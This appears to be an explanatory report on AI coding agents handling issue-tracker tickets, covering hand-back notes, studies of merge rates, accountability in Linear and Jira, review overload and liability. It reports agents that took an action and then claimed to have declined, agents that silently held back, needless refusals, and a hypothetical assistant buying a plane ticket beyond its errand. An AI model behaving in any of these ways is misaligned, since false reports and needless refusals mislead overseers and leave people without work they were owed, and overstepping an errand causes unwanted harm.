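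According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false premises, such as a ticket that attributes a problem to the wrong release. The older rules about refusing, like those about ranking instructions, probably still apply.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Deliberately handing in weaker work as if it were Claude's best would be deceptive. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should be open that it isn't helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector".

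On most tickets, a refusal without a reason is nearly useless because nobody knows what to fix. Keeping the reason private makes more sense on a public project, where an explanation might reveal a security hole. A company can use its standing instructions to require agents to give reasons and to specify where to send sensitive ones.

OpenAI states in the Model Spec that its models don't fully meet these goals yet. In *AgentAbstain*, agents held back but didn't clearly say so in 17.8% of the runs where they should have declined. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have declined. A reviewer should therefore check that a ticket marked "declined" has no changes attached.

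### The cost of each mistake

A needless refusal leaves people with work the agent could have done, and may delay that work past a deadline. But people can see a refusal, while a plausible but wrong change takes up a reviewer's time and may still reach customers.

Mehta found many such changes when he ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks with real bugs. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. On 19 tasks, it submitted a wrong patch in all five runs. Those patches tended to be similar, so running the agent again to check its answer would often have produced the same mistake.

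Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted patches in only 70% of its runs but solved 50% of the tasks. Mehta describes the runs without a patch as honest abstention. But on every task where Gemini never submitted a patch, it had been repeating the same commands, so it may just have got stuck.

Some needless refusals are unavoidable. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) trained a model that could decline tasks, then forced it to answer the ones it had declined. It failed on 58% of all tasks and 86% of the declined ones, so about 14% of its refusals were needless.

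Suppose the same proportions held for tickets. Reading 100 hand-back notes at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. The refusals would prevent 86 wrong changes, saving 86 hours at Atlassian's figure of one hour of a senior engineer's time per wrong change. That leaves a net saving of 61 hours, but people would spend 56 of them if they did the other 14 tickets themselves at four hours each. If the lead could instead reply "Go ahead" and restart the agent, people would avoid most of those 56 hours of work.

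As with asking questions, how readily the agent should hand work back depends on the ticket. If a wrong change would be obvious in review, the agent might as well attempt it and mark the result as a draft. The agent should be quicker to hand back work that changes the contents of a customer's file.

### A hand-back note for the export ticket

Suppose the agent has written the faster query, the largest accounts still time out, and the product manager hasn't replied. A good note could read:

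> This ticket is partly done. The customer who complained still can't export her account, and she needs the file by Friday. With the faster query in the linked pull request, an account with two million records exports in 22 seconds, but her account is larger and still reaches the 30-second limit. The agent left the limit unchanged because raising it to ten minutes slowed the database last year. The product manager needs to decide whether the largest accounts should get one complete file by email, which takes longer, or a separate file for each year. The agent hasn't started either option and can continue once someone adds the decision to the ticket and assigns it again. In the meantime, the team lead may be able to find someone with database access, which the agent lacks, to run this customer's export by hand before Friday.

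The support worker can tell from the opening line that she shouldn't call the customer with good news yet. "Unable to complete because of insufficient information" would also be true, but nobody could act on it.

The note should go on the ticket as well as in the pull request. GitHub says that when Copilot finishes, it updates the pull request's description and may list resources it couldn't reach and suggest next steps. The support worker and product manager may never open the pull request, so the lead may have to copy the note to the ticket.

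The ticket must also stay open. On GitHub, a pull request that contains "Fixes" and the issue's number closes the issue when somebody merges it into the main branch, so the agent should link the two without that word. Otherwise, merging the faster query on Wednesday could close the ticket while the customer is still waiting for her file.

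## What have organizations found when agents take tickets?

Most results so far come from benchmarks, where nobody needed the code, but some organizations have published what happened when they gave agents tickets from their own trackers. Agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That figure counts proposed changes, so it doesn't show how many tickets agents finished.

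### Atlassian's HULA

In 2024, Atlassian gave its engineers HULA, a program inside Jira that planned and wrote code for work items. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a team from Atlassian and two Australian universities, follows each item through the process.

An engineer picked a work item and a repository. HULA, running on GPT-4, listed the files to change and proposed a change to each. The engineer edited or approved this plan, and HULA then wrote the code. The engineer reviewed the code, could ask for another attempt, and decided whether to open a pull request for colleagues to review.

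By mid-September, 2,600 people had access to HULA, and it was available on more than 22,000 work items. Over two months, engineers tried it on 663 of them, or about 3%.

| Stage | Work items left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer tried HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
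| Team merged it | 56 | 59% |

Only 8% of the items ended in a merge. Far more items were dropped after the engineers had seen the code than at any other stage, even though they had already approved the plan for it. An approved plan was therefore weak evidence that the engineer would want the resulting code. Some engineers may have reused parts of the code without opening a pull request through HULA, and the 8% figure would not include those cases.

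In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA to generate code, 61% agreed that the code was easy to understand and modify, but only 33% agreed that it solved the task. Fourteen complained that it took effort to put enough context into the ticket description. Three saw this as a benefit because using HULA encouraged them to write better descriptions.

In a separate test on 369 finished Atlassian work items, the median description was 75 tokens long, compared with 295 in SWE-bench Verified. HULA found an average of 30% of the files that needed changing for Atlassian's items and 86% for the benchmark's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggest that agile teams share the missing details in meetings and chats. But Atlassian's items also covered more programming languages and usually required changes to more files, so the short descriptions explain only part of the gap, and nobody measured how much.

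Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported a total of about 900 merged pull requests. The company's engineers had submitted more than 950,000 in 2024 alone. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current agent would probably take many more items to a merged pull request.

### Copilot in Microsoft's dotnet/runtime

Stephen Toub of Microsoft published a larger and more recent count in March 2026, covering dotnet/runtime, the public repository for the core of .NET, Microsoft's software development platform. Over ten months, maintainers asked Copilot for 878 pull requests. They merged 535, closed 253 without merging and had yet to decide on 90. Copilot's success rate, which Toub measured as the merged share of decided pull requests, was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft employees and 79.7% for outside contributors.

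Only 464 of Copilot's pull requests link to a ticket. Maintainers can also start Copilot with a typed prompt, so the 67.9% success rate includes work that didn't start from a ticket. Of the linked tickets, 39% were less than a day old when a maintainer assigned them, and 20% were more than two years old. The team had agreed that the old ones were worth fixing but had never found the time.

Toub assigned more than 20 tickets from his phone in an hour, after checking that each looked clear and manageable. One was to make .NET reject an odd but harmless way of writing search patterns. Copilot made the change, which required rewriting some existing tests. Toub saw from those tests that the team had allowed the syntax on purpose, so he closed the pull request and the ticket. An agent that compared the request with the tests could have returned the ticket at the start.

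Copilot's success rate in its first month was only 41.7%. The repository had no standing instructions, and a firewall kept Copilot from downloading what it needed to build the code. The success rate for pull requests was 38.1% before the team began fixing these problems and 69% afterward. Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model. Any programmer would struggle without being able to compile the code, but the two rates are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, because at most 24 pull requests came before the fixes began, and the team later had newer models and more practice at choosing tasks.

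"Vague bug reports produce vague fixes," Toub writes. The team now writes descriptions carefully, even when it will assign the ticket to Copilot minutes later. A precise ticket can still lead to a fix that is too narrow. One engineer reported a bug in how .NET decodes a text format called Base64, with an example and a hint about the cause. Copilot fixed that case correctly, but the engineer then noticed other variations of the same problem and had to open a second pull request for them.

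### Why maintainers reject agents' work

Several research teams have used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests to open-source projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests from five agents and found that maintainers had merged 71.5%. OpenAI's Codex accounted for about two-thirds of the pull requests and had a merge rate of 82.6%. The other four agents together had a merge rate of 51%.

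The table puts their results by type of task beside Microsoft's. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft leaves out undecided pull requests.

| Type of task | dotnet/runtime | AIDev projects |
|---|---|---|
| Removing old code | 84.7% | not given |
| Tests | 75.6% | not given |
| Bug fixes | 69.4% | 64% |
| Documentation | 68.1% | 84% |
| New features | 64.5% | not given |
| Making code faster | 54.5% | 55% |

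The export ticket belongs in the last row. Toub explains that Copilot can implement a specified optimization but has trouble determining whether a change makes the code faster. His team therefore requires measurements for every such change.

Ehsani and colleagues also looked for the main reason for each of 600 rejections. In 38% of cases, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request. Another 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed automated builds or tests. Maintainers said they didn't want the feature in 4% of cases, or 7% of those where the researchers could identify a reason other than neglect. In about 1%, the agent's description of its change showed that the agent had misunderstood the task.

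At Microsoft, an AI model sorted the 253 closed pull requests by why they were closed. It attributed 44% to drafts that expired or that people abandoned, 16% to a wrong approach, and 8% to a design the team decided against. Another 8% were useful explorations, such as a prototype that proved not worth adding, and in 2% the problem had already been fixed. Unwanted changes were a minor cause of rejection in both studies, though maintainers may ignore changes they don't want instead of rejecting them.

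Neither study can show how often a vague ticket caused a failure. The researchers started from the pull request, and AIDev doesn't include the instructions given to most agents, so Sayagh could study only Copilot. If an agent misread "large accounts" in the export ticket, a researcher would probably record an incorrect implementation, or a merge if the reviewer missed the mistake.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from popular projects and found clear technical failures in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for process reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejected bug fixes to problems with the agent's provider that kept the agent from doing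 the work, including cases where Copilot reached its request limit.

### Who uses agents in Linear

Linear has access to both the tickets and the pull requests. In *AI usage patterns in software teams*, Qi (2026) counted the paid users who had used Linear's AI features in the previous 30 days.

| Function | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 12% | 34% |
| Engineering | 12% | 30% |
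| Founders | 14% | 30% |
| Design | 6% | 22% |
| Sales, marketing and similar | 5% | 18% |

By June, product staff were more likely than engineers to use these features. The table is only a rough guide to who delegates coding, because people can use an AI feature without giving a ticket to a coding agent.

Linear also reports that people outside engineering are committing code, in a passage reprinted in skybrian-links' *AI usage patterns in software teams*, but how much is hard to tell. SaaStr, a business-software blog, reports that the number of Linear issues with pull requests attached by engineers, product staff or designers rose sevenfold during 2026. Because that figure combines the three groups, engineers could account for nearly all of the growth. The figure also doesn't show whether reviewers accepted the changes.

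Teams that connected a coding agent to Linear went from 21 pull requests a week to 65 over two years, while teams without one went from 8 to 10. Linear acknowledges that the first group was already more productive before coding agents existed. Those teams may also have hired more people or had more to build, and either would increase pull requests even without an agent.

Qi notes that the data cover only Linear's customers and only the AI use that happens inside Linear. A team that runs agents from a programmer's laptop could therefore look as if it hardly used AI. The customers include OpenAI, Cursor and Cognition, which build coding agents. A hospital or bank with an old Jira installation may have a very different experience, but Linear's figures can't show whether it does.

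### Do more pull requests mean more finished tickets?

Will Larson's *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) describes his work at Imprint, a financial technology company that uses agents but doesn't sell them. In his best seven days in November, he merged 170 pull requests, 153 of them written by agents running on Imprint's own cloud system. He had started at 5 to 10 a week.

An early obstacle at Imprint was having too few structured issues that an agent could use. In June, the whole company moved from Jira to Linear, partly so that people and agents could add issues easily, including from Slack. Imprint had also found that many of the internal documents it wanted to give its agents were wrong, so it corrected or deleted them. Later the problem was poor code from the agents, then slow approvals, and eventually Larson ran out of straightforward work. Agents can also propose changes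 to the company's configuration settings, but a person must approve each one.

This is Larson's count of his own merged work. He doesn't say how many attempts failed or how many tickets the 170 pull requests resolved.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) counted pull requests and resolved tickets at 718 firms, using records through March 2026 from the analytics company Jellyfish. They compared how each firm's output changed after it adopted AI coding agents with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't adopted them yet. Adoption raised the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of resolved Jira issues rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

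To check whether each ticket had come to represent more work, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average. They attribute the lack of extra finished tickets to a bottleneck in code review.

This is the best evidence here on whether agents help companies finish more tickets. The economists didn't sell the tools, and Jellyfish checked the paper only for confidential information. But the result is an average over whole firms, including engineers who rarely used an agent, and it covers agents started in any way, not just from tickets. The data also end before the newest models came out.

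Atlassian found a similar increase in pull requests with its coding agent, Rovo Dev. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that repositories that adopted Rovo Dev merged 19% more pull requests a month than similar repositories that hadn't. Matching the repositories makes the comparison fairer, but Atlassian was measuring its own product and counted merged pull requests instead of finished tickets.

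### Comparing the cases

| Case | Source of the work | Human checkpoints | Result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULA, 2024 | Atlassian's own work items | Engineer approves plan and code, then colleagues review | 56 merged out of 663 tried | Atlassian and academics |
| dotnet/runtime, 2025–26 | Tickets from staff and the public, plus typed prompts | Maintainer starts Copilot, then people review | 535 merged out of 788 decided | Microsoft |
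| AIDev projects | Open-source work, usually with no record of the instructions | Differ by project | 71.5% merged | Academics |
| Imprint, 2026 | Company work, tracked in Linear | Approvals, with a person approving configuration changes | Up to 170 merged in seven days | The engineer himself |
| 718 firms, to March 2026 | Company work, tracked in Jira | Differ by firm | 23% more pull requests, no clear rise in finished tickets | Academics with Jellyfish's data |

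Agents did best on routine work with an obvious end point. Engineers at Atlassian praised HULA for simple tasks, and at Microsoft, Copilot did best at removing old code. Larson used agents on his laptop for 17 pull requests that needed finer judgment, mostly about the user interface, and left the rest to the cloud system. A written specification may help too. In another Microsoft project, where many changes implement a published standard, Copilot's success rate was 77.3%. That project is also much smaller and newer than dotnet/runtime, which makes it easier for an agent to work in.

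People sometimes improve tickets before assigning them, but none of these studies counted how often. Toub's team writes some tickets specifically for Copilot, and he sometimes adds his own theory about the cause of a bug. In Linear, AI now writes just under half of all issues. Engineers spent an average of 28 minutes a month creating and sorting issues in June 2026, up from 24 a year earlier, while product staff spent about the same time. If people were carefully rewriting every ticket by hand for an agent, those times would probably have risen more.

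The amount of steering differed greatly between tools. In dotnet/runtime, 30% of Copilot's merged pull requests needed no further changes after a person first commented, and people added commits to 52%. Maintainers added commits to only 10% of merged pull requests written by people. Peralta and colleagues found a similar amount of help for Copilot, with reviewer feedback or commits in 29 of 49 merged pull requests. For Codex, they found either in only 1 of 167. People may also have steered Codex in the chat before anyone opened a pull request, where the researchers couldn't see it.

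When an AI model sorted the human comments on Microsoft's merged pull requests, only 1.8% questioned Copilot's overall approach. Most of the advice concerned specific lines of code. This suggests that Copilot usually understood the tasks that ended in a merge. The worst misunderstandings would mostly be in pull requests that the team closed without merging, which the 1.8% figure excludes.

Nobody has yet shown whether agents do better on tickets from insiders or from the public. Outside contributors filed 31% of the dotnet/runtime tickets that went to Copilot on the day they arrived, and half of those reached it within 2.7 hours. Toub doesn't give a separate success rate for them, and such a rate would cover only public tickets that a maintainer had already read and judged suitable. Comparing dotnet/runtime with HULA doesn't help either, because the agents, the code and the years all differ.

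### How selection distorts merge rates

People tend to give an agent tickets they expect it to finish, so its merge rate depends on their choices as well as its ability.

Suppose the export company has 100 tickets, of which 40 are clear and 60 are vague. The team would merge the agent's work on 80% of the clear tickets and 40% of the vague ones. If the lead assigns only the clear tickets, the team merges 32 changes, a merge rate of 80%. A year later, the team would merge a better agent's work on 85% of the clear tickets and 50% of the vague ones, so the lead assigns it all 100. The merge rate falls to 64%, although the agent has improved on both kinds of ticket and the number of merged changes has doubled to 64.

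Something similar may explain Microsoft's figures. Copilot's monthly success rate in dotnet/runtime stayed close to 71% from December to March, while the number of pull requests rose from 87 in December to 196 in February. The team may have been giving a better agent harder work. Toub also says the team had learned to avoid open-ended tasks, which would push the rate up, so the agent's performance could have changed in either direction even though the rate stayed flat.

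The choice of tasks can also lower a merge rate. Some of Copilot's closed pull requests were experiments that nobody firmly intended to merge. LinearB, an analytics company unrelated to Linear, reports in *The AI engineering productivity gap* that teams merged 79% of autonomous agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of those written without AI. On another page, LinearB gives 32.7% for "AI pull requests" and 84.4% for manual ones. The company suggests that part of that gap is because companies often give agents low-priority work and leave it unclear who is responsible for the result. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found a much smaller gap, with maintainers accepting 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's.

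The merge rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. HULA's was 59% when measured against pull requests, 15% against items for which it wrote code, and 8% against all items engineers tried it on. Copilot opens its pull request before writing anything, so abandoned attempts lower its rate. Excluding the decided pull requests in dotnet/runtime that contained no changes would raise its success rate from 67.9% to 73.1%. Codex users could generally review the finished change before deciding whether to open a pull request, which may explain part of the large difference between Codex and Copilot in AIDev.

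Microsoft's result on human help has the same weakness. Copilot's pull requests succeeded 86% of the time when a person added commits and 55% of the time when nobody did. The added commits must have helped some of them succeed, but people also rarely repair a change they expect to close, so the gap partly reflects which pull requests they chose to work on.

A merge doesn't prove that the ticket is finished, either. The export change that left three years of transactions out of a customer's file would count as a success in every merge rate above. Microsoft's team later reverted 3 of Copilot's 535 merged pull requests, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of other merged pull requests. Copilot's low revert rate is reassuring, but it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo completely.

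A company could get a fairer answer by assigning tickets at random. The lead would first list every ticket the team might give an agent, including the vague ones, then toss a coin to decide whether an agent or a person takes each one. After a month or two, the team would compare the two groups of tickets by how many were finished, how many hours people spent on them, and how many were returned for more work. The team could leave risky tickets off the list, but the result would then apply only to the rest.

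## Who answers for the result?

The export change left out closed sub-accounts, so the customer's auditor has a file with three years of transactions missing. Somebody now has to explain the mistake to the customer, correct the file and perhaps pay for the damage. People often use the word "responsible" for all of these duties, although they can fall on different parties.

Responsibility here means being assigned to do the work. Accountability means having to explain the result and, if it is bad, fix it and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The coding agent was responsible for writing the export change, the team lead is accountable for it inside the company, and the company is probably liable to the customer.

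An agent can write an explanation and a second patch, but nobody can discipline it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider judging an agent by its record over time, as one would an apprentice, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. They note that the agent still wouldn't be accountable in the same way, because an AI system can't be sanctioned.

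### How Linear and Jira show who is accountable

When someone delegates an issue to an agent in Linear's tracker, a human stays the assignee. Senthil Nathan explains that giving an issue to a colleague transfers the responsibility for it, while someone who gives it to an agent still has to check the work and answer for it. Before Linear introduced delegation, people sometimes found an agent with dozens of issues and couldn't tell who was behind them, so they didn't know whom to talk to if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Linear also considered putting the agent's part in a sub-issue, but sub-issues have their own status and owner, and Linear wanted a closer link between the person and the agent.

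Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* still includes the principle that "an agent cannot be held accountable." According to Linear's *Assign and delegate issues*, the assignee remains responsible for the work, and the issue's activity feed records every change of assignee or agent and who made it.

Linear isn't entirely consistent about which human is accountable. Its documentation names the assignee, while Saarinen (2026), in *How to Design for Human-agent Interaction*, names the person who "set the agent loose". These are usually the same person, but not if the lead delegates a ticket whose assignee is on holiday. In that case, the team should agree on who is accountable before the agent starts.

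Jira, by contrast, initially listed the agent as the assignee. When agents arrived in February 2026, people picked them from the same menu as colleagues. Atlassian wrote in its launch post that Jira keeps track of the work, "so agents become accountable members of the team". Here "accountable" seems to mean that people can see what the agent is working on, which is useful but doesn't make anyone responsible for the result. A suggestion on the company's public tracker, *Bulk Management of Rovo Agent Visibility in Jira "Work Items" Surface*, also reports that customers with many agents had trouble telling them from people in the shared menu.

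Atlassian has since changed its wording. Its *Your Jira board just got a new kind of teammate* (2026) still puts agents in the assignee field, but adds, "The person stays accountable, and the agent does the heavy lifting." The display seems to have changed too. Atlassian's current help page describes adding an agent through a separate "Agents" button and shows the agent "co-assigned" beside a person. This is closer to Linear's design, although the help page doesn't say whether the person or the agent answers for the result.

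The two trackers also differ in what a colleague can find out after the export fails.

| Question | Linear | Jira |
|---|---|---|
| Which human answers for it? | The assignee | Presumably the person beside the agent, if the team has agreed on that |
| Did an agent work on it? | Yes, the issue names the agent | Yes, anyone with access to the work item can see this |
| Who brought the agent in? | The activity feed shows this | Jira sends the agent that person's account ID |
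| What did the agent and that person discuss? | Others on the team can follow the session | Only that person can see it, unless they share the outcome |

The last row matters most for the export. Atlassian's *Integrate remote agents with Jira*, updated in October, explains that conversations with an agent are private to the user and that Jira doesn't automatically copy them to the work item. Suppose the product manager drags the export ticket into a new column, which triggers an agent. Its questions and progress reports go only to her. If she doesn't notice them, the lead may never learn that the agent was unsure about closed sub-accounts.

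At the launch, an Atlassian representative told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Jira records every agent action as it does every human action. These records help an investigation only if the investigator has access to them.

### Controls that tie a change to people

The co-author line on Copilot's commits makes the lead easy to find, but it gives little information about who decided what. The agent came up with the filter, and the lead would be listed as co-author even if he had never read it.

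The lead can't give the required approval for work he assigned to Copilot, so a second person would also have to approve the export change. She would look at the change afresh but might know less about the ticket. If she approves it because the lead has already called it sensible, the record will list another approver, but the change will have received hardly any extra scrutiny.

GitHub won't let anyone change a protected branch until certain conditions are met, such as an approval and passing tests. Microsoft says existing protections also apply to Copilot. They wouldn't have stopped the export filter, because every test passed and two people approved it.

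Audit logs are more useful after a failure. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, intermediate results and handoffs, along with the context it had at the time. For the export, an investigator would see in such a log that the agent looked at the account page and copied its filter. They would know within minutes that rows were missing because the agent had guessed what people wanted, and wouldn't waste time looking for a programming error.

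Regulated firms often go further and require separation of duties, so no one person can both make a change and put it into use. The payment-card industry's security standard, for example, requires that manual code reviews be done by someone other than the code's author.

Coding agents make it less clear who the author is. If Copilot counts as the author, the lead who wrote its instructions could claim to be an independent reviewer. GitHub's approval rule prevents the person who assigned the ticket from acting as that reviewer, but it doesn't prevent an engineer from writing a detailed ticket, asking the lead to assign it, and then approving the result. A firm that wants authors and reviewers to be separate should count everyone who shaped the agent's instructions as an author. An AI reviewer that the same engineer configured wouldn't make the review independent either.

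### How the trail to a person breaks

Reid and colleagues separate two problems: finding the agent that caused a failure, and finding the person who authorized what the agent did. Within one organization, they describe three ways to lose track of that person:

- Several people or teams use the same account. If four teams run agents as "build-bot", the log shows only that build-bot changed the export.
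- One agent serves several people, and nobody records whose task it was doing. The company can identify the agent but not whether the lead or the product manager sent it.
- The agent has its own account, but the company's identity system doesn't link that account to an accountable person.

The framework treats all three as gaps that existing technology can close. It proposes giving each agent its own lasting identity, linking that identity to a named owner, and preventing the agent from using shared credentials or those of the person it works for.

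Linear follows this advice by creating a separate user for each agent, with its own access token. Jira's developer guide instead requires an outside agent to sign in as the person who called it whenever it fetches more information from Jira. This keeps the agent from reading anything that person couldn't read. But if a log records only the person's name, nobody can tell later whether the person or the agent opened a file. Jira sends the agent both account IDs at the start of most tasks, so the agent's developer can avoid this problem by recording both.

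Different organizations can also hold different parts of the record. The export company has the ticket and the pull request, while the agent's vendor may have the record of what the model read and did, so neither can reconstruct the failure alone. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A small company can't impose that on a large vendor, but before signing up it can check how long the vendor keeps session records and who can get them.

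Even a complete log may not show a single cause. The support worker left details out of the ticket, the agent copied a filter that made sense on another page, two reviewers found it reasonable, and nobody had created a test account with a closed sub-account. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance instead of relying on finding one decisive actor afterward.

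### Whether the owner has real control

An owner named in advance is easy to blame for a failure but may not have been able to prevent it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

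One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame when the handover goes badly.

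Code review has a similar weakness. The agent does the work, a person gets a final chance to catch mistakes, and afterward everyone can point out that a person approved it.

Elish doesn't think this happens in every automated system. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known, and the operators couldn't see the malfunction. She also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society can't hold machines accountable in the same way. She objects to blame that doesn't match how much control a person had. Her article is about public perceptions rather than legal liability.

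A company can test for such a mismatch by asking whether the owner knew about and accepted the ticket, could see and understand what mattered, had enough time, and could stop or undo the work. In one of Atlassian's examples, a bug arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday, and an automation rule assigns it to a coding agent. The engineer is off for the weekend and reviews the proposed fix on Monday. She didn't choose to start the agent, but she has real control over the merge if she understands the code and has time to read it.

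Linear's triage rules can assign a ticket to a person and delegate it to an agent in the same step, so someone can become the owner of a ticket without having seen it. A company could fix this by having the agent wait until that person accepts the ticket, or by making the rule's author the owner until then.

The lead in the export case had some control. He chose to start the agent, he read its assumption about closed sub-accounts, and he could have rejected the change. He didn't know what an auditor needs, but he could have asked the product manager. It is fair to hold him accountable for not asking, but much less fair to treat him as the only cause.

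### When approval becomes a formality

The lead's position would be weaker if he were approving dozens of changes a day. Suppose he is responsible for 40 agent changes a week and has six hours for reviews. That leaves nine minutes for each, including the time to read the ticket. At 80 changes he would have four and a half minutes, and his approval would be weak evidence that he had reviewed the change carefully.

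*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Human review became less common and less thorough.

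| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By the end, about one in three pull requests had no human review. Late in the period, the company had also begun to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

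Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. He and colleagues warn that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. People also had more reversals to deal with. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

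Human attention has declined at other organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the others. Part of the fall may be due to longer changes with more routine lines. Pull requests with AI use were also less likely to get a formal human review, by a median of about eight percentage points.

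Saarinen accepts that a person who must approve every step ends up rubber-stamping. He would instead do the important work earlier by giving the agent good context and constraints, then let it run and take responsibility for what it produces. In the export case, a standing instruction to ask before changing the contents of a customer's file would have stopped the filter, however busy the reviewers were. But the person who delegates a ticket often can't change the agent's permissions or standing instructions. If an administrator controls those, the administrator should share accountability.

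Reviewers can also use AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. An AI summary can save a reviewer time on the code, but it won't include what the customer's auditor expects unless someone has written that down.

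Reid and colleagues would limit how much each reviewer has to approve. Automated checks could handle changes that are low-risk and easy to reverse, leaving reviewers more time for the rest. If the queue still grew past a set limit, the company would pause some agents or add reviewers. They also suggest testing reviewers with planted mistakes. The export company could put ten faulty changes into the queue, with a safeguard against merging them, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch eight with plenty of time and three on a normal day, the workload is the problem, and blaming the reviewer who approves the next bad change won't fix it.

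### Who pays for the harm

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes that at least one human entity, such as a person or a company, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an AI agent causes. The aim is to give somebody a reason to prevent the harm.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on basic precautions for each party, so that after a failure people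 can check who didn't take theirs. They don't recommend a particular way to divide accountability.

Existing law makes somebody liable in many such cases. In the United States, liability depends mainly on state contract and negligence law. US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it, so the export company can't escape a claim by blaming its coding agent. Employers are also generally liable for careless work that employees do as part of their jobs. When one business causes another a purely financial loss, many courts leave the matter to the contract between them. The customer's claim would therefore depend largely on what the company promised about its exports and whether the contract limits damages. The company's chances of recovering money from the agent's vendor would likewise depend on the vendor's terms.

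In the European Union, national contract law would decide most of the same dispute. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally, so a company whose audit file is missing rows would have to rely on other law. The European Commission also proposed rules to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

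The company alone is therefore probably liable in this case, whoever approved the change. That protects the lead from a large bill and gives the company a financial reason to improve its process. It doesn't settle who inside the company should have acted differently.

### Tracing the failed export

| Party | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Support worker (reporter) | The customer needed the whole file for an audit | Put that in the ticket before anyone assigned it |
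| Team lead (assigner and first reviewer) | The agent had guessed what belongs in an export | Ask the product manager before approving |
| Second reviewer | The same guess, since it was in the pull request | Ask who had confirmed it |
| Other team (code owner) | Perhaps that customers use exports as records | Reject the filter, if it was in that team's code and needed its approval |
| Company (employer) | Agents were changing customers' files, and no test account had a closed sub-account | Require a decision from the product manager, and add the test |
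| Vendor | Agents often guess when a ticket is incomplete | Make the agent ask, and make sure new information reaches it |

If the support worker learned about the audit after the lead had assigned the ticket to Copilot, and she then mentioned it in a comment, Copilot wouldn't have received it. GitHub documents this limit, so the company could have known about it. In that case, it would be unfair to blame her for a vague ticket.

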